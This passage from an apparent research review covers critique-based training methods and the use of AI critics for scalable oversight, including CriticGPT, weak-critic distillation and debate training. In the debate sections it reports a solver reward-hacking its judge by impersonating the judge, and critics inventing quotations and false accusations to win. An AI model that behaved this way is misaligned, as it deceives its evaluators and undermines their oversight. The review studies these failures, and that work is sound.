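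The better reward model also produced a slightly better assistant. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 84.8 to 87.1 after training with EnGRICH's judgements as the reward, but fell to 83.7 after training with the GRPO reward model.

### Turning critiques into preference pairs

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used critiques to reduce the need for human labels. Researchers at Anthropic wrote roughly ten principles and had a model apply them to its own responses. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the model suggests an app. When prompted to criticise this response, the model writes that the response invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then writes a revision that advises against breaking into the wifi.

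The model could repeat the critique and revision with a different principle each time. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions, without the critiques. Revisions written after a critique were more harmless than revisions written without one.

The preference pairs came from a separate stage, in which the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt and another model chose the better one according to a principle. These choices, along with human preferences about helpfulness, were used to train the reward model for reinforcement learning. The critiques therefore affected the pairs only by changing the model that wrote the responses.

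A more direct method treats the revision as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) used DPO on such pairs as a baseline. It raised LLaMA2-13B-chat's score on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, from 81.1 to 83.2, but barely helped the base model, LLaMA2-13B, which went from 1.9 to 3.1. A base model may revise too poorly for its revisions to serve as good preferred responses.

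### Critiques that mark the words to avoid

Xu and colleagues' own method, contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), uses a critique to find the faulty tokens in an answer. It needs no revision. The model calculates the probability of each token twice, once with the real critique $c^-$ in the input and once with false praise $c^+$. A token counts as faulty if

$$p(y_t \mid x, c^-, y_{<t}) > \lambda\, p(y_t \mid x, c^+, y_{<t}),$$

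where $\lambda$ controls how strict the test is.

Suppose the answer to the jacket question is "25% off and 10% on make 15% off, so €68," and the critique is that it combines the percentages wrongly. Given this critique, the model might assign "15%" a probability of 0.60, because the critique makes that mistake more predictable. Given praise instead, the probability might be 0.30. If $\lambda$ is 1.2, the token counts as faulty, since 0.60 is more than 1.2 × 0.30 = 0.36. The opening "25%" might have probabilities of 0.90 with the critique and 0.88 with praise, so it would pass.

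Training then makes faulty tokens less likely when the model is given only the question, by adding a loss proportional to $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. It treats the other tokens as ordinary targets. The critique separates the bad part of an answer from the rest, which a preference label can't do.

Xu and colleagues trained on 1,317 critiques from Shepherd. An AlpacaEval score is the percentage of a model's responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

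| Training | LLaMA2-13B | LLaMA2-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 81.1 |
| Answer, then critique | 7.1 | 33.2 |
| Answer, with the critique in the input | 10.2 | 36.7 |
| Revision | 4.0 | 79.3 |
| DPO, revision preferred to original | 3.1 | 83.2 |
| CUT | 61.1 | 90.7 |

CUT scored 61.1 on the base model, far above the other methods but still well below the chat model's starting score. Training on an answer and then its critique looks similar to CFT, but it badly damaged the chat model. The important difference is probably that this baseline counts the flawed answer in the loss, while CFT masks it.

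Finding the faulty tokens was essential to CUT. When Xu and colleagues penalised every token of a flawed answer instead, training failed to converge.

### Direct comparisons

Xu and colleagues also compared CUT with DPO on the same responses, four for each of 1,000 UltraFeedback instructions. DPO trained on preference pairs formed from GPT-4's existing scores, while CUT trained on critiques. CUT led on AlpacaEval by 37.5 points with one model and 23.0 with another, but scored slightly lower than DPO on two multiple-choice tests. With up to 3,000 instructions, CUT generally matched or beat DPO.

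CUT had an important advantage over DPO in this comparison. UltraFeedback's original critiques worked poorly because they mostly praised the responses, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new ones that focused on faults, but DPO still used the original scores. CUT also trains directly on the acceptable parts of responses, while DPO only compares whole responses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult.

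Evidence from training judges, however, favours preference learning over critique training. In the EnGRICH study, SFT on critiques did worse than DPO on both models, although SFT used only the 12,000 of 60,000 pairs that had human critiques. In the LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiment, reinforcement learning on preferences also did better than imitating written judgements of the same pairs.

None of these studies compares CFT with DPO for training a solver on the same mathematics problems. CUT is a different method from CFT, and the judges were learning to choose between responses, a task that preference labels match exactly. The results therefore can't show whether CFT improves mathematics performance more than training on pairs of right and wrong answers would.

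### Which signal suits which task?

In mathematics and programming, a preference label often adds little, because a program can check which of two answers is correct. A critique can still show where the error is, so critiques are the natural choice for these tasks if the critic is good enough to find it.

A poem or a message of condolence has no correct answer to check against. A preference label directly records what someone liked, while a written reason may leave out what decided their choice. But a model trained on labels alone can learn the wrong preference. Just and colleagues note that one person may prefer a long response because it is thorough and another a short one because it is concise. When the reasons in their training data mentioned conciseness, the trained model wrote much shorter responses. Tasks like these therefore benefit from both signals, with the label used to check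 the critique.

Budget often determines whether developers collect critiques, because a person can choose between two responses quickly but takes longer to write a good critique. Hurried critiques may be of little use. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which trained a reward model for images and text, found that annotators' brief reasons didn't significantly improve the model until they were expanded. A developer with a limited budget can collect preferences for many pairs of responses and human critiques for a small share of them. In the EnGRICH study, accuracy improved as the number of human critiques rose from none to 12,000, and even the smaller sets helped.

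Critiques also slow down a reward model after training, because it must write one before scoring each response. Reinforcement learning may need millions of these scores. CFT and DPO avoid this delay, since the finished model answers directly.

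## Can trained critics help people supervise models?

Trained critics help people find flaws they would otherwise miss in summaries and short programs. The critics also report flaws that don't exist, and there is little evidence that they help with work that has no known answer to check against.

### Checking a claim instead of a whole answer

If the person or model judging answers in preference learning keeps missing a certain kind of flaw, training can make that flaw more common. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to help people judge work that is too long or difficult for them to check alone.

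Critiques may help because checking a reported error is often easier than finding it. Suppose a reviewer has 500 lines of code and too little time to trace them all. If the reviewer reads in a critique that line 212 divides by zero when a list is empty, they can test this by running the program with an empty list, without understanding the rest of the code.

Critiques won't help people supervise models on every task. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about how to deal with climate change. A critique of the answer may raise a complex economic question, which may depend on predictions about the climate, so the critique is as hard to check as the answer.

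### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a passage and also to criticise such summaries. They computed the loss only on the critique, not on the passage or the summary. Critique fine-tuning (CFT) did the same two and a half years later, but Saunders and colleagues wanted their critiques to help human readers.

In one example, the narrator of a story admires a quiet king who does all the work himself, and at the end thanks him by the name "Minecraft Steve". A summary of the setting describes a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the summary should mention the story takes place in a video game.

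In the main experiment, annotators listed as many flaws as they could find in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by the model. Annotators working alone found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries, and those who saw the critiques found one in 78%.

Some of those extra criticisms could have been bad suggestions that the annotators accepted. Saunders and colleagues therefore had other annotators write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the critiques probably helped, but how much is uncertain. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted readers.

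The task was easy enough for a person to do in about ten minutes, and annotators had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed. A careful reader might have gained less from the critiques. Also, the critic had learned only by imitating human critiques, so its training didn't reward it for being persuasive.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

A critic is of limited use if it can tell that an answer is bad but can't say why. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between these two abilities by comparing two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each answer had a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the milder valid criticism.

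If the model could explain every flaw it detected, critiques should work at least as well as estimates. For summaries they worked less well, and the gap showed no sign of narrowing with larger models. Critiques also did worse on a logic puzzle, but they did better than estimates on addition problems and reading comprehension.

The gap doesn't prove that the model noticed particular flaws and failed to report them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise an annotator's writing style and expect that person's summaries to be poor. That would help it choose between two answers without giving it anything useful to write in a critique.

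### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques code. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT quoted the faulty check, warned that users could get around it with similarly named folders, and recommended a safer comparison.

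To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good. Their ratings became the training data for a reward model. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

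The contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, also wrote critiques themselves, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. When other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them, they preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's natural errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and they expect that some people could outperform CriticGPT.

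The result on natural errors is more relevant to supervision, because the critic trained mostly on inserted bugs. But this test included only errors that a person had already caught, so it provides little evidence about errors that people miss.

A further experiment used CriticGPT to look for such errors in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the data wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that far only 6% of the time.

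The critic probably found many real errors, but the comparison exaggerates its effect. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and flagged answers are more likely to be bad even if the reviewer never sees the critique. Some reviewers may also have believed false criticisms. Showing the critiques for only half of the flagged answers would separate these effects.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. People who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and included fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, so people mainly helped by filtering its output.

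A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also invents more. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets the bonus for each comment. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 with two comments and another scores 0.7 with five. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the shorter critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the longer one wins by 1.7 to 1.4.

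They don't know which setting would be best for supervising a model. Finding out was too expensive, because they would have had to collect separate ratings with the critic at each setting, train a model on each set of ratings and compare the results. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better training, but warn that a critic could also give all the raters the same bias.

### A weak critic for a stronger model

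In these experiments, the critic was about as capable as the model it criticised. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker model's critiques could improve a stronger one. They reason that a weak critic needn't solve the problem, because a general suggestion, such as checking a boundary case, may be enough for the stronger model to correct itself.

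They first tried this without any training. The strong model answered, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it.

| Strong model | Weak critic | Test | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini | IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 75.0 |

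The AIME gain is two problems out of 60. The IFEval gain is large, but much of it may come from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues also had the strong model revise its answers using harmful critiques, choosing, where possible, ones that had turned a right answer wrong. With 16 attempts per prompt, the model met the instructions at least once for 77.8% of prompts without revision, 88.0% with the harmful critiques and 90.8% with the ordinary ones. Revision without any critique would be a better control, since some prompts may have had no harmful critique.

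Harmful critiques led the strong model to solve fewer GPQA Diamond questions. With four attempts, it solved 74.8% of the questions without revision, 77.3% with ordinary critiques and 68.2% with harmful ones.

Jin and colleagues therefore filter the critiques before training on them. A critique must be relevant and useful as guidance, and the strong model's refined answer must be correct. As in some earlier methods, the strong model with the critique then acts as a teacher for the same model without it. For a question $x$, the model's first answer $y$ and a critique $c$, the loss is

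$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big).$$

KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions without the critique are from its predictions with the critique, which training holds fixed. The model then writes new answers, and the weak critic criticises them in the next round.

On IFEval, Phi-4-14B's average score rose from 61.6 to a peak of 68.7, which was also its final score. On 121 science questions from GPQA, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 38.2 to 42.7 in its best round but fell back to 39.3 by the last. Picking the best round requires questions with known answers, and Jin and colleagues used the test questions themselves.

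This is oversight only in a limited sense, because the first filter requires checking whether the refined answer is correct. A program can check this for IFEval, but for the science questions, someone must already have the answers. The weak critic supplies advice, and the developer uses the answer key to select which advice the model learns from. A developer with an answer key could use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead, but Jin and colleagues don't report how well RLVR or any other training method would have done on the same questions.

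The method could still be useful for oversight if training on checkable questions made a model better at questions nobody can check. Researchers could also replace the answer key with the weak model's own verdicts, though this would let through more bad critiques. An experiment on either would be a stronger test of the paper's claim that weak critiques can guide strong models where reliable labels are unavailable.

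### A critic in front of a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used none of the known answers in the main training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge model supplies the reward. Reward hacking is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, a model trained on its own verdicts learned to write more convincing wrong answers.

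The solver and critic in this experiment were the same model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different prompts. The solver answered a competition mathematics problem, the critic commented on the answer, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the answer was correct. The judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25, so raising one's reward lowered the other's.

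Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. RLVR, which did use the known answers, reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

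They measured how reliable the judge was with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge approves, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and the MCC is 0.52. If the judge becomes lenient and approves 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 73%, but the MCC falls to 0.25.

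The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments to its answers that were written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic was present, the solver did not impersonate the judge or the critic, but it still skipped steps.

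Part of the stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run without a critic at the same lower rate would show how much this contributed. The two-point difference in peak accuracy is also less certain than the reported 99.87% probability that debate was better suggests, because that figure, as the paper acknowledges, treats several answers to the same question as independent.

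In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train only the critic, and let it either support or criticise the solver's answer. The critic learned to reach the right verdict reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the critic clearly had some ability to recognise wrong answers and couldn't easily use that ability to help the judge decide correctly.

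Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model can detect and what it can usefully write. Here the judge may be the cause, either because its judgments were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or because it changed them too rarely. Training the critic with a more capable judge would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Critiques that mislead the judge

Rewarding a critic for winning encourages it to attack correct answers. In the debate experiment, one version of the prompt told the critic to say so when a solution was correct. It often did this early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding meant losing the reward. It pointed out genuine gaps in the solver's reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real.

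With no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, so these limits also keep critics from explaining them fully.

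Letting the solver reply is another defence. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solver's answer and falsely accused it of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could write a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. However, the solver used capital letters and made accusations of its own in its rebuttals.

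Results from other teams are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with false objections. The models in that study could solve most of the problems before training, which may explain part of the difference.

People are best protected from a critic's false claims when they can check its critiques. People working with CriticGPT could run the code and look things up, and they removed some of its false claims. False claims that the reader can't test are harder to guard against. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a bad one.

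### Errors that neither model can see

A critic with the same training as the solver may make the same mistakes. In the original CFT study, GPT-4o sometimes repeated an error from the answer in its critique and then approved the answer. In all three of Jin and colleagues' revision tests, the weak critic came from the same family as the strong model. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data.

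There are two reasons to expect a critic to be useful anyway. Recognising an error can be easier than avoiding it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT's answers that the first human rater had missed, even though it started from the same checkpoint as the versions of ChatGPT in the study.

However, people had to confirm each of those problems, so an error that both the critic and the people missed would never appear in the results. Planted flaws help with this because the researchers know about them in advance. But a person chose each flaw, and the errors that models make naturally may be different. A good test would use natural errors found by a slow, independent method, such as formal proof, and compare critics from the solver's own model family with critics from other families.

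### Judging work without an answer key

A critic must also identify which flaws matter. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, but a research proposal can have several weaknesses and still be the best one available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

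Guessing would score 50%, and none of the other 18 models did clearly better than that. With so many models, one might reach 60% by luck. But Fable 5 scored only 48% when it had little time to reason, which suggests that the extra reasoning helped. Anthropic's later model Opus 5 scored near chance, so newer models aren't necessarily better judges.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's estimated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs.

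The researchers were unreliable too. Before discussion, two researchers who judged the same proposals agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. After they discussed the proposals with a colleague, agreement was 68% among judgements they were strongly confident in, but only 49% overall. The benchmark contains only confident judgements with a clear difference in score, so its 77% applies to the easier cases. The benchmark also measures agreement with ten researchers' opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

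A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before discussing them. More time and the chance to look up earlier work might improve both scores.

A model with poor overall judgement could still write useful critiques. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the researchers' disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about relevant earlier work. A critic could point out either problem, and the researcher could check it in minutes. But a critique can't easily settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

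Models do much better when an experiment can show whether an idea works. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks with measurable results. The models chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. The model could test an idea and change its approach when the result was poor, whereas a critic of a research proposal has to judge the idea before anyone has tried it.
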